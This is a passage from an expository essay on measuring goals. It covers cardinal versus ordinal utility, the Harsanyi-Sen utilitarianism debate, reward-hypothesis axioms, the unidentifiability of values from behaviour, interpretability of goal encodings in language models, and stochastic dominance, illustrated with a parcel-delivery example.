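
To see that no other transform works, suppose the expected values of both u and v represent the same ranking of gambles. Let w be the worst outcome and z the best, and take any outcome x between them. By continuity, x is exactly as good as a gamble with some chance p of z and w otherwise. Both functions must give the gamble the same value as x, so

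u(x) = (1 − p)u(w) + p u(z) and v(x) = (1 − p)v(w) + p v(z).

The probability p is the same in both equations because the agent's preferences alone determine it. Every outcome therefore lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both scales. The scales can differ only in where they start and how long they are, so v is a positive affine transform of u.

### Measuring utility with the standard gamble

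The proof also gives a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0 and u(9) = 1. We then ask the agent to consider a gamble that delivers 9 parcels with chance p and 0 otherwise, and to say what p would make it as good as a sure 4. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so u(4) = p. There is only one such p, because independence implies that a higher chance of the better outcome makes the gamble better.

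The table gives the answers of three agents that rank sure outcomes identically. The ratio in the third column equals (1 − p)/p.

| Utilities of 0, 4 and 9 parcels | Chance of 9 that is as good as a sure 4 | Step from 4 to 9, divided by step from 0 to 4 | Choice between a sure 4 and a 60% chance of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 9 (true count) | 4/9, about 44% | 5/4 | Gamble |
| 0, 2, 3 (square root) | 2/3, about 67% | 1/2 | Sure 4 |
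| 0, 1, 1,000 | 1/1,000, or 0.1% | 999 | Gamble |

Any answer strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with preferring more parcels to fewer. Cardinalists conclude that the ranking of sure outcomes leaves out a real fact about the agent. For three outcomes that fact is a single number, and each further outcome adds another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature in a passage Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Temperature too was a number only up to a monotone transform until the development of thermometry narrowed the admissible transforms to linear ones.

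We can also use gambles to compare differences directly. Bowling and colleagues point out that A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when a 50-50 gamble between A and D is as good as a 50-50 gamble between B and C. To find out whether an agent values the step from 4 to 9 parcels more than the step from 0 to 4, we can offer it a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 9 or 0. The agent whose utility is the true count takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 4.5, against 4 for the sure option. The square-root agent refuses it, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.5, against 2 for the sure option. By changing the probabilities, we can also find that one difference is, for example, 5/4 of another.

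### Rewards as cardinal goals

Bowling and colleagues brought this view into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximize a numerical reward. They wanted to know when the reward hypothesis holds. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. Abel and colleagues had tested the idea in 2021 by treating a goal as an ordering of policies, which are rules for acting, and had found orderings that no reward depending only on the agent's most recent experience could express. Bowling and colleagues instead define a goal as a preference between gambles, which are probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations and actions).

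The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms then give every history a utility. Each step's reward could be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but computing it might require remembering the entire history. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. This axiom assigns each possible step a discount factor between 0 and 1, and requires that putting the step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by that factor.

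Suppose a day spent repairing the van has a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent must spend that day before either of two futures begins, the better future's advantage shrinks to nine tenths of its size. That fraction is a ratio of differences, so it has no meaning on an ordinal scale. Bowling and colleagues give it a meaning by stating the axiom entirely in terms of gambles. For example, with a discount factor of 1, an agent with an even chance of either future does not care which one the repair day would delay.

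They proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be represented as maximizing the expected discounted sum of some such reward. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant can now change the preference, because the total depends on how many steps a history contains. Suppose an agent gets one unit of reward per parcel and doesn't discount. One day with 9 parcels then beats two days with none, 9 to 0. If we add 10 to each day's reward, the two idle days win, 20 to 19.

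The theorem therefore shows how much a designer assumes by giving an agent its goal as a reward, but it does not show that every goal has this form. Bowling and colleagues present their result as a list of conditions for the reward hypothesis, not as a judgment of whether it is true. They note that completeness rules out having no preference at all between two options, not even indifference, as some people might between justice and mercy. They also acknowledge that independence made early readers skeptical of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and that it is relevant to forms of reinforcement learning in which agents avoid risk or pursue several objectives.

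### Whether choices between gambles measure strength of preference

Even someone who accepts all the axioms can deny that u measures how much better one outcome is than another. If expected utility ranks gambles correctly, so does any increasing function of expected utility. For the square-root agent, let V be the square of expected utility. For sure outcomes of 0, 4 and 9 parcels, V equals the number of parcels. For a 60% chance of 9 parcels, V is (0.6 × 3)² = 3.24, which is less than 4, so the agent still refuses the gamble.

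The same agent can therefore be described in two ways. In the first, each further parcel matters less to the agent than the last, and the agent values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In the second, every parcel matters equally, but the agent is cautious and values a gamble at less than its average. The uniqueness clause does not rule out the second description, because it covers only functions whose averages represent the ranking. V is not one of these functions, since its average in the 60% gamble is 5.4, not 3.24.

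The objection became prominent in a dispute about utilitarianism, the doctrine that overall good is the sum of well-being. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that he took to justify this doctrine. Suppose each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and an overall moral ranking also satisfies them and favours any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then, with suitably chosen units, the overall ranking orders gambles by the sum of everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to equate well-being with this kind of utility.

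The parcel numbers show what is at stake. Suppose two customers both rank gambles like the square-root agent, and a depot can send 4 parcels to each of them, or 9 to one and none to the other. Their utilities add up to 4 in the equal case and 3 in the unequal case, so Harsanyi's sum favours equality. But if a customer's well-being is proportional to the number of parcels received, the totals are 8 and 9, and a utilitarian should favour the unequal distribution. (This assumes that we can compare the two customers' units, a separate problem that Greaves sets aside.)

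Daniel Ellsberg, later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, had drawn the underlying distinction in a 1954 article on classic and current notions of "measurable utility". In the older sense, utility was an amount of satisfaction that people might detect by introspection. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, it was an index for predicting choices between gambles. Both could be cardinal, but because they rest on different methods of measurement, nothing guarantees that they agree. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Ellsberg, who was 23 at the time, with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the utility function. Milton Friedman preferred to call it a "choice-generating function", according to Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*

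Sen held that welfare numbers can reflect a person's own views about welfare, reached by introspection, whether or not anyone can derive the numbers from behaviour. Harsanyi saw no point in a second notion of welfare that plays no part in evaluating policies, and in a 1977 rejoinder called Sen's proposal an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have believed that a concept needs a measurement procedure to have a definite meaning, while Sen believed that introspection was enough. Greaves rejects both views. The first would rule out "mass" and "force" in Newtonian mechanics, since nobody can define either by measurement without using the other or some similar term. The second would let people claim to be asking a real question with a word they had just invented.

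Greaves defends Harsanyi in a different way, by comparing well-being to the size of a cubic package. A package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to the area of a face or to the volume. Everyone agrees which of two packages is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle what "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi made no mistake by choosing one of its possible meanings and proving that utilitarianism is true under it.

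This defence is persuasive only if critics can't point to another scale that "well-being" already referred to. Greaves knows of three attempts to specify one without relying on von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. One counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, which works only if there are finitely many. Another equates happiness with some physical quantity in the brain, such as a firing rate, but neuroscientists would have to find a suitable one. The third derives a scale from tradeoffs between the different things that make a life go well. None of these is secure enough to show that Harsanyi chose the wrong scale.

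Other theorists start with strength of preference. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, traces this approach to a 1936 paper by Franz Alt, which derived cardinal utility from comparisons between changes, such as judging that going from 0 to 4 parcels is a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 9. Such a judgment might concern a 50-50 gamble or what happens in two successive periods. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, attribute a related position to Patrick Suppes, who took utility to represent differences in preference but still wanted to connect it to choices. They treat this as the major departure from ordinalism.

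If an agent has both kinds of preference, whether the two scales agree is a substantive question. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which they agree. The key assumption is that when two options differ in only one state of the world, the strength of preference between them does not depend on what they both yield in the other states. Suppose a fair coin decides how many parcels the square-root agent delivers, and we raise the number on heads from 4 to 9. Expected utility rises by 0.5 whether tails yields 0 parcels or 4, but V rises by 1.25 if tails yields 0 and by 2.25 if tails yields 4. The assumption therefore rules out V as a measure of this agent's strength of preference. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two scales to match up to a positive affine transform.

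These results supply what Harsanyi's argument lacked, but they do so by adding an assumption about strength of preference to the axioms about gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, makes a similar point about one of John Broome's defences of Harsanyi. He concedes that another defence, by Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not find this a compelling reason to treat the utilities as cardinal.

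The dispute matters more for utilitarianism than for the question of what goal an agent has. Utilitarians add numbers across people, so their totals depend on whether they use u or V. An agent deciding what to do needs only a ranking of gambles, which is the same under both. Either function also distinguishes the square-root agent from the agent that needs only a 4/9 chance of 9 parcels, whereas the ranking of sure outcomes is the same for both agents. Cardinalists can therefore stop claiming that u measures felt intensity and still maintain that the ranking of sure outcomes is only part of the goal.

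### Separating attitude to risk from utility

Another criticism is that u combines how much an agent values each outcome with its attitude to risk. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari called risk aversion and the diminishing value of wealth "horses of different colors" that expected utility theory treats as one.

Alaoui and Penta argue that the theory can separate the value of an outcome from the attitude to risk. They write u as g(f(x)), where f(x) is the value of having x for certain and g captures only the attitude to risk. They define f(x) as the amount of an imagined second good that the agent considers as valuable as x. They require that the value of a sure bundle be f(x) plus the amount of the second good, and that having more of that good never change how the agent ranks gambles over x. They prove that g must then be either a straight line or an exponential curve with a single parameter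 α, where a positive α means a dislike of risk.

Now suppose an agent values every parcel equally, so that f is the true count, but dislikes risk, with α about 0.207. Its utility is (1 − e^(−αx))/α, and its break-even chance in the standard gamble is 2/3. The square-root agent gives the same answer if it doesn't dislike risk as such but values later parcels less. The standard gamble correctly measures u in both cases, but it can't show how much of u's curvature comes from f and how much from g. Choices between gambles over parcels can't separate the two without a yardstick or some further assumption.

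Some theorists drop the independence axiom. John Quiggin proposed a rank-dependent theory in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a closely related one, risk-weighted expected utility, in 2013. Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting the better outcome or one at least as good. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

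Suppose an agent's utility is the true parcel count and r(p) = p², so the agent weights an uncertain gain by less than the gain's probability. It values a 60% chance of 9 parcels at 0.36 × 9 = 3.24, so it prefers a sure 4. Its break-even chance is 2/3, because (2/3)² × 9 = 4. An observer who assumed expected utility would therefore set u(4) at 2/3, when it should be 4/9, and mistake this agent for the square-root agent.

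The two agents would choose differently between some other gambles. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads the agent gets 9 parcels, and on tails it gets either a sure 4 or the 60% gamble, whichever it has chosen. Choosing the sure 4 gives an even chance of 4 or 9 parcels, which the risk-weighted agent values at 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.25. Choosing the gamble gives an 80% chance of 9 overall, which it values at 0.64 × 9 = 5.76. This agent therefore prefers the gamble, although it preferred the sure 4 without the coin. The square-root agent still prefers the sure 4, with an expected utility of 2.5 against 2.4, as independence requires.

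A defender of independence would call the reversal irrational, since both options yield 9 parcels on heads. On Buchak's view, the agent can reply that the coin reduces the chance of getting nothing from 40% to 20%, which makes the gamble more acceptable. If that reply is reasonable, a full description of the agent's goal must include r as well as u, and the standard gamble alone can't measure either.

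But these theories still require a cardinal utility scale. The weights multiply differences in utility, so a positive affine transform of u leaves every preference unchanged, but other increasing transforms generally change some. If we keep r(p) = p² but replace the true count with its square root, the break-even chance rises from 67% to about 82%. The exception is a weighting function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single probability. Only one outcome then enters the calculation, and the agent maximizes a quantile.

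## The view that a variable is a goal only together with the rule that uses it

On a third view, ordinalists and cardinalists are both wrong to ask what a goal variable means on its own, because a variable has no effect on what an agent does until something uses it. A thermometer reading can control a heater or a refrigerator's compressor, and nobody can tell which from the reading alone. According to this view, a goal consists of a variable, a function (the reader) that turns the variable's values into utilities, and a decision rule that turns utilities into choices. An observer who recovers only the variable has one part of a goal, and the variable's scale matters only in combination with the other parts.

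### How a reader can undo a rescaling

Let z be the true variable and g the agent's reader, so that an outcome's utility is g(z). The observer recovers w = h(z), where h is an unknown strictly monotone transform. Such a transform has an inverse, h⁻¹, so we can define a new reader that first undoes the transform and then applies g:

g̃(w) = g(h⁻¹(w)).

For every outcome, g̃(h(z)) = g(z), so the utilities are unchanged. The agent therefore makes the same choices whether it maximizes average utility, median utility or anything else that depends only on utilities and probabilities.

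Suppose the agent's utility is the true parcel count, and the observer has recovered its square root, which is 0, 2 or 3. The new reader squares these values and gets back 0, 4 and 9, so the agent still prefers a 60% chance of 9 parcels to a sure 4. The preference is also unchanged if the observer has recovered the negative root, because squaring 0, −2 and −3 gives the same counts.

The rescaling does harm only when someone separates the variable from the rule that uses it. For example, an engineer might build a new machine that maximizes the average of the recovered square root. The machine would turn down the gamble, as the square-root agent does. If the engineer had recovered the negative root instead, the machine would try to deliver nothing.

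The argument proves that a suitable reader exists but doesn't show how to find one. Camera footage of the depot contains no information about g, and the observer doesn't know h. An observer who could also offer the agent standard gambles might fit a reader to w directly, without working out h. For the true-count agent, this reader would assign utilities of 0, 4/9 and 1 to the recovered values 0, 2 and 3, which are the squaring reader's outputs divided by 9.

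A more awkward feature of the argument is that h needs an inverse but doesn't have to be monotone. Suppose the outcomes of 0, 4 and 9 parcels have the serial numbers 17, 3 and 88 in the depot's log. A reader with a lookup table can turn the serial numbers into 0, 4 and 9, so the serial number and the table together also make up the agent's goal. Yet few people would call the serial number a goal variable. Defenders of the third view must either limit how complicated a reader may be or accept any variable that has a different value for each outcome.

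Philosophers have studied the same manoeuvre for belief. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit expected utility theory also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as the formula for valuing gambles changes too. One version replaces each probability p with c = 9p + 1 and values a gamble by summing c × u − u over its outcomes instead of p × u, where u is the outcome's utility. Each term equals 9pu, so every gamble gets nine times its expected utility and the ranking stays the same.

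Suppose the true-count agent can choose between a sure 4 parcels and a 40% chance of 9. The ordinary values are 4 and 3.6, so it should take the sure 4. The changed beliefs are 10 for the sure outcome and 4.6 for the 40% chance. With these beliefs, the changed formula gives 36 for the sure 4 and 32.4 for the gamble, so the agent still takes the sure 4. The ordinary formula gives 40 and 41.4, so the agent would wrongly take the gamble.

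Two packages of beliefs, utilities and formulas that always lead to the same choices may not describe the same mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares six such packages. If beliefs are only a way of summarizing preferences, all six are equivalent. The draft defends a view on which beliefs are psychologically real and only four of the packages, including the one above, are equivalent. A fifth distorts the probabilities and adds an attitude to risk that undoes the distortion, so it yields the same preferences, but on this view it describes a different psychology. Likewise, two combinations of variable and rule may not be the same goal even if they always lead to the same choices.

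### When several parts of a model must share one rescaling

An agent that plans ahead has to predict its goal variable as well as evaluate it, so it uses the variable in more than one place. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe a model with parts that infer the state of the world from observations, predict how actions change that state, and assign a utility U(a, s) to taking action a in state s. A learner may recover each part only up to some class of transforms. In the results they collect, these are mostly reorderings and linear changes of scale, not arbitrary monotone transforms.

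Let T be the transform from true states to recovered states, and Ũ the recovered utility function. Kori and Russo's condition on utility is

Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s).

With a single variable and T = h, this is the compensation argument. The prediction part must respect the same T, so predicting the next state with the true model and then applying T must give the same probabilities as applying T first and then predicting with the recovered model. Actions must also affect corresponding parts of the state, and translating a state into an observation and back must return the original state. When all these conditions hold, corresponding policies have the same expected total utility, so the best policy in the recovered model corresponds to the best policy in the true one.

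If one part uses a different transform, the guarantee about behaviour fails, even though each part may be acceptable by its own standard. Suppose the utility part squares its input because it is designed to receive square roots, but the prediction part outputs true counts. The model then values a sure 4 parcels at 16 and a 40% chance of 9 at 0.4 × 81 = 32.4, so it takes a gamble that the true-count agent would refuse.

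Kori and Russo's condition plays roughly the same role for behaviour that causally valid measurement plays for causal estimates. It specifies what a recovered model must preserve, but does not prove that any method can learn such a model. A learner also cannot check the equation directly, because the true utility function and the transform T are unknown. Kori and Russo leave a rigorous formalization, practical algorithms and experiments to future work.

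### Why behaviour does not determine the pair

If a goal is a variable together with a rule, an observer has to find both, but behaviour shows only their combined effect. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies this problem for an observer who wants to learn a person's values. It represents those values by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state. A planner p turns R into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every state. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion.

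They assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy π and how the environment works, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible with the policy. This is true because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

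The result depends on not knowing how rational the agent is. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent maximizes its reward, an observer who watches it in enough different environments can infer the reward function, except for its zero and unit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this, including optimal behaviour, perfect generalization to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of optimality because people make systematic mistakes.

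Someone who acts on a guess about the reward can therefore do very badly. A policy's regret is how far its value falls short of the best achievable value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

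The reason is that a policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R. Its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst values, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Suppose a helper can deliver up to 9 parcels and delivers 4. That is 5 too few if the person wants as many as possible, and 4 too many if the person wants none. The two regrets add up to 9 however many parcels the helper delivers, so they can't both be below 4.5.

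Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the compatible pairs degenerate. The table lists these three, along with the ordinary explanation and its negation, for an agent that always delivers as many parcels as it can.

| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parcels | Picks the highest reward | Wants parcels and is good at getting them |
| 0 for everything | Follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | Wants nothing |
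| 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 otherwise | Picks the highest immediate reward | Wants only to act as it does |
| −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 otherwise | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Wants to act differently and never does |
| Minus the number of parcels | Picks the lowest reward | Wants no parcels and always fails |

All five pairs predict the same deliveries. But a machine built to promote the agent's reward would bring more parcels under the first pair and keep parcels away under the last.

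### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair compatible with the policy π, a short additional program can apply the pair's planner to its reward function to get π, and then use π to build any of the three degenerate pairs. The complexity of each degenerate pair therefore exceeds that of the simplest pair by at most a small constant. The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann count a language as reasonable if it can express these steps briefly.

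A similar argument covers the last row of the table. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program is only two minus signs longer, so preferring the simpler program does not reliably distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum complexity. They give arguments for this but no proof. A reasonable pair must quantify every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so a particular decomposition seems to contain information that the policy does not. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating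 values from mistakes, despite a long search.

These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated. They are weaker evidence that it is more complicated than the simplest program for the behaviour, as the conjecture requires. If people act by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might use the true pair. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus some extra code, so the true pair would be slightly simpler.

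This objection barely helps rule out the negated pair. Even if the true pair is the simplest, its negation is only two minus signs longer, and in a language whose basic command is to minimize a function, the negation could be shorter. Such a small, language-dependent difference in length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves parcels or hates them.

Physicists could also rewrite any law with a double negation, but this causes no problem because both versions make the same predictions. A defender of the third view can say the same about goals. Negation is a strictly monotone transform of the reward, and the rule −p undoes it, so the first and last rows of the table are one goal written in two ways. This is the compensation argument again, and it is a good reply for anyone who only wants to predict the agent.

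But one reason to infer a reward function, instead of only predicting or copying a person's behaviour, is to build a machine that achieves the person's goals better than the person can. Such a machine has to use the reward from the pair without the planner, which is the one use that the compensation argument doesn't cover.

### What access to the agent's workings could add

Compatibility, as defined, depends only on behaviour. A planner and reward form a compatible pair whenever p(R) equals the observed policy, regardless of what happens inside the agent, and the theorem and the simplicity results all rely on this. An observer who could inspect the agent's internals could also require the planner and reward to correspond to steps the agent actually carries out. For example, the planner in the second row of the table ignores the reward. If an experimenter changed the agent's internal record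 of what each delivery is worth and the agent's choices changed as a result, that would be evidence against this pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, judging Bob's hand from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, judging his hand from his manner. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each leads to a call when combined with its way of judging the hand.

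The first version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know which Alice was playing, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this question of what the label means the old problem of symbol grounding. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also argues that attempts to find goals inside a system depend on what its internal states mean.

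Experiments can supply some of that meaning. Suppose we find an unlabelled number in Alice's head. If it rises whenever Bob's hand looks weaker, it probably tracks her chance of winning. We could then raise it artificially and see whether Alice calls or folds.

Researchers can already do something like this with language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose combined output encodes the task the model is about to do. To read the encoding, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was happening. When they took the encoding three tokens before the model began writing the code for a task,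 the answers matched that task more than 90% of the time, counting partial matches. When they inserted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same task in C++.

The method fits the third view well, because the researchers interpreted the encoding by giving it to the system that normally uses it. It also shows what the model will do before the model does it, which observing behaviour alone cannot do. But the encoded goals are tasks from the prompt. They identify which operation comes next and have no scale on which one improvement could be twice as large as another. The model can also get the goal without these heads, since blocking all 122 from attending to the task left its performance largely intact. Blocking a wider set of 250 reduced it sharply.

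Looking inside a network can leave more than one answer about what it computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation of a simple logical function. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exactly one of these two inputs is true". Two incompatible algorithms for this function both matched the network's internal workings perfectly, each in several places.

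In larger networks, the outcome depends on how much freedom the interpreter has. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by looking for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. They then swap internal states between runs and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a grammatical task.

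This is the serial-number problem on a larger scale, with a map so powerful that it performs the computation credited to the network. Allowing only linear maps would prevent this, but would also exclude the squaring reader that recovers parcels from their square root. The third view needs a class of readers between these extremes, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests that a successful map's simplicity is some evidence that the network contains what the map finds.

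Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm leaves one ambiguity. Suppose the delivery agent's code computes a number for each route and always chooses the lowest. We can take the number to be a cost and the agent to be competent, or take it to be what the agent wants and the agent to be reliably self-defeating. The code and the outcomes it steers towards are the same under both readings, so on the third view there is nothing further to learn about the goal. Anyone who wants to help the agent, however, must assume that it mostly steers towards what it wants, and must decide which exceptions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and could not have learned to do so from observed behaviour alone.

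## Which choices between gambles survive a rescaling

An observer who knows an agent's utility only up to an increasing transform can predict some of its choices between gambles but not others. For example, the observer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the agent will prefer an even chance of 9 parcels or none to a sure 4. An agent that maximizes the expected number of parcels takes the gamble, while one that maximizes the expected square root of that number refuses it. The observer can be certain, however, that the agent prefers a 60% chance of 9 parcels to a 50% chance, if it gets nothing otherwise.

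A theorem identifies which choices an observer can predict. It applies to agents that maximize expected utility, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require, and assumes that the observer knows which end of the ranking is better.

### First-order dominance

One gamble first-order dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to yield that amount or more. Lecture slides from MIT state the theorem that one gamble dominates another if and only if every agent with a nondecreasing utility function likes the first at least as much as the second.

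To see why, split utility into steps. Let s₁ be the step from 0 to 4 parcels and s₂ the step from 4 to 9. Every gamble yields at least u(0). It adds s₁ whenever the agent delivers at least 4 parcels, and s₂ whenever the agent delivers 9, so

expected utility = u(0) + P(at least 4) × s₁ + P(9) × s₂.

An increasing transform can change the sizes of the steps between levels, but it can't make any of them negative, and it doesn't change the probabilities. So if one gamble is at least as likely as another to reach or exceed each level, it has at least as high an expected utility on every scale. For amounts that vary continuously, notes from Princeton University derive the same result using integration by parts. Expected utility becomes u(b) − ∫u′(x)F(x)dx, where b is the largest possible amount and F(x) is the probability of getting x or less. A gamble with a lower F everywhere has a smaller integral,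 so its expected utility is higher.

Conversely, suppose the first gamble is less likely than the second to reach some level. We can choose an increasing utility function with a very large step up to that level and tiny steps everywhere else. The chance of reaching that level then decides the comparison, so the second gamble has the higher expected utility. When neither gamble dominates, each is more likely than the other to reach at least one level, so a suitable increasing function can make either one the better choice.

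The table shows a dominated pair, A and B, followed by the undecided pair from the start of the section.

| Gamble | Chance of at least 4 | Chance of 9 | Average on true count | Average on square root | Average on scale 0, 1, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% of 0, 30% of 4, 50% of 9 | 80% | 50% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 500.3 |
| B: 30% of 0, 30% of 4, 40% of 9 | 70% | 40% | 4.8 | 1.8 | 400.3 |
| Even chance of 0 or 9 | 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 500 |
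| Sure 4 | 100% | 0% | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A beats B by 0.1 × s₁ + 0.1 × s₂, which is positive on every increasing scale. The even chance beats the sure 4 by 0.5 × (s₂ − s₁), which is positive only if the second step is larger than the first. The even chance has the higher average number of parcels, but that isn't enough for dominance. As the Princeton notes point out, a gamble with a higher average can vary so much that an agent with a concave utility function likes it less.

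Dominance settles a smaller share of comparisons when there are more outcomes. If we draw two gambles at random, giving equal weight to every possible set of probabilities over k outcomes, one dominates the other in 2/k of cases. That is every case with two outcomes, two thirds of cases with three, and a fifth with the ten outcomes from 0 to 9 parcels. Dominance probably settles a smaller share of real decisions than of random ones, since an agent that has to think about a choice has usually discarded the dominated options already.

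An observer who knows that utility is concave can settle more cases. One gamble is a mean-preserving spread of another if it adds variation without changing the average. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* proves that, for two gambles with the same average, every agent with an increasing concave utility function likes the first at least as much as the second exactly when the second is a mean-preserving spread of the first. The 4/9 limit on gambles between 9 parcels and 0 follows from this result, which too helps only an observer who can count parcels.

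Dominance can also serve as a training target. *Safe RLHF*, an earlier method, limits the average harmfulness of a language model's responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces that limit with a dominance condition on the whole distribution of harm scores, and reports less harmful responses with similar helpfulness. Another advantage is that an exact dominance condition stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the harm scores.

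### Measuring the curve

Where dominance is silent, the choice depends on how the utility function bends. The standard measure of this is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion,

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Multiplying utility by a positive constant multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels, and adding a constant changes neither. A is therefore the same for every version of a cardinal utility. It also determines a smooth utility function up to a positive affine transform, because we can recover the slope from A, apart from a constant factor, and then add up the slope to get u. A thus contains exactly what a cardinal utility has and a ranking lacks.

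A is zero everywhere for the true count and 1/(2x) for the square root, which is 1/8 at 4 parcels and 1/18 at 9. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt 2013, a reprint of a 1964 article) related such a measure to the risk premium, the amount an agent would give up to avoid a risk. For small risks, the premium is about half of A times the variance. If the square-root agent has 4 parcels and faces an even chance of gaining or losing one, this formula gives a premium of 1/16 of a parcel, or 0.0625, and the exact figure is 0.0635.

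Now pass u through a further increasing function h, so that the new utility is v = h(u). The chain rule gives

A_v(x) = A_u(x) − u′(x) × h″(u(x))/h′(u(x)).

A concave h has a negative second derivative, so it raises risk aversion, and a convex h lowers it. Taking the square root of the true count adds 1/(2x) to A, and squaring the result subtracts it again. An observer who knows utility only up to an increasing transform can't rule out any smooth increasing h, so A could be any continuous function.

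Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, gives three equivalent conditions for comparing two agents: the first agent's utility is a concave transform of the second's, the first's coefficient A is at least as high everywhere, and the first's certainty equivalent is at least as low for every gamble. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as a gamble. For an even chance of 0 or 9 parcels, it is 4.5 parcels for the true-count agent and 2.25 for the square-root agent.

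### The price of cooperation

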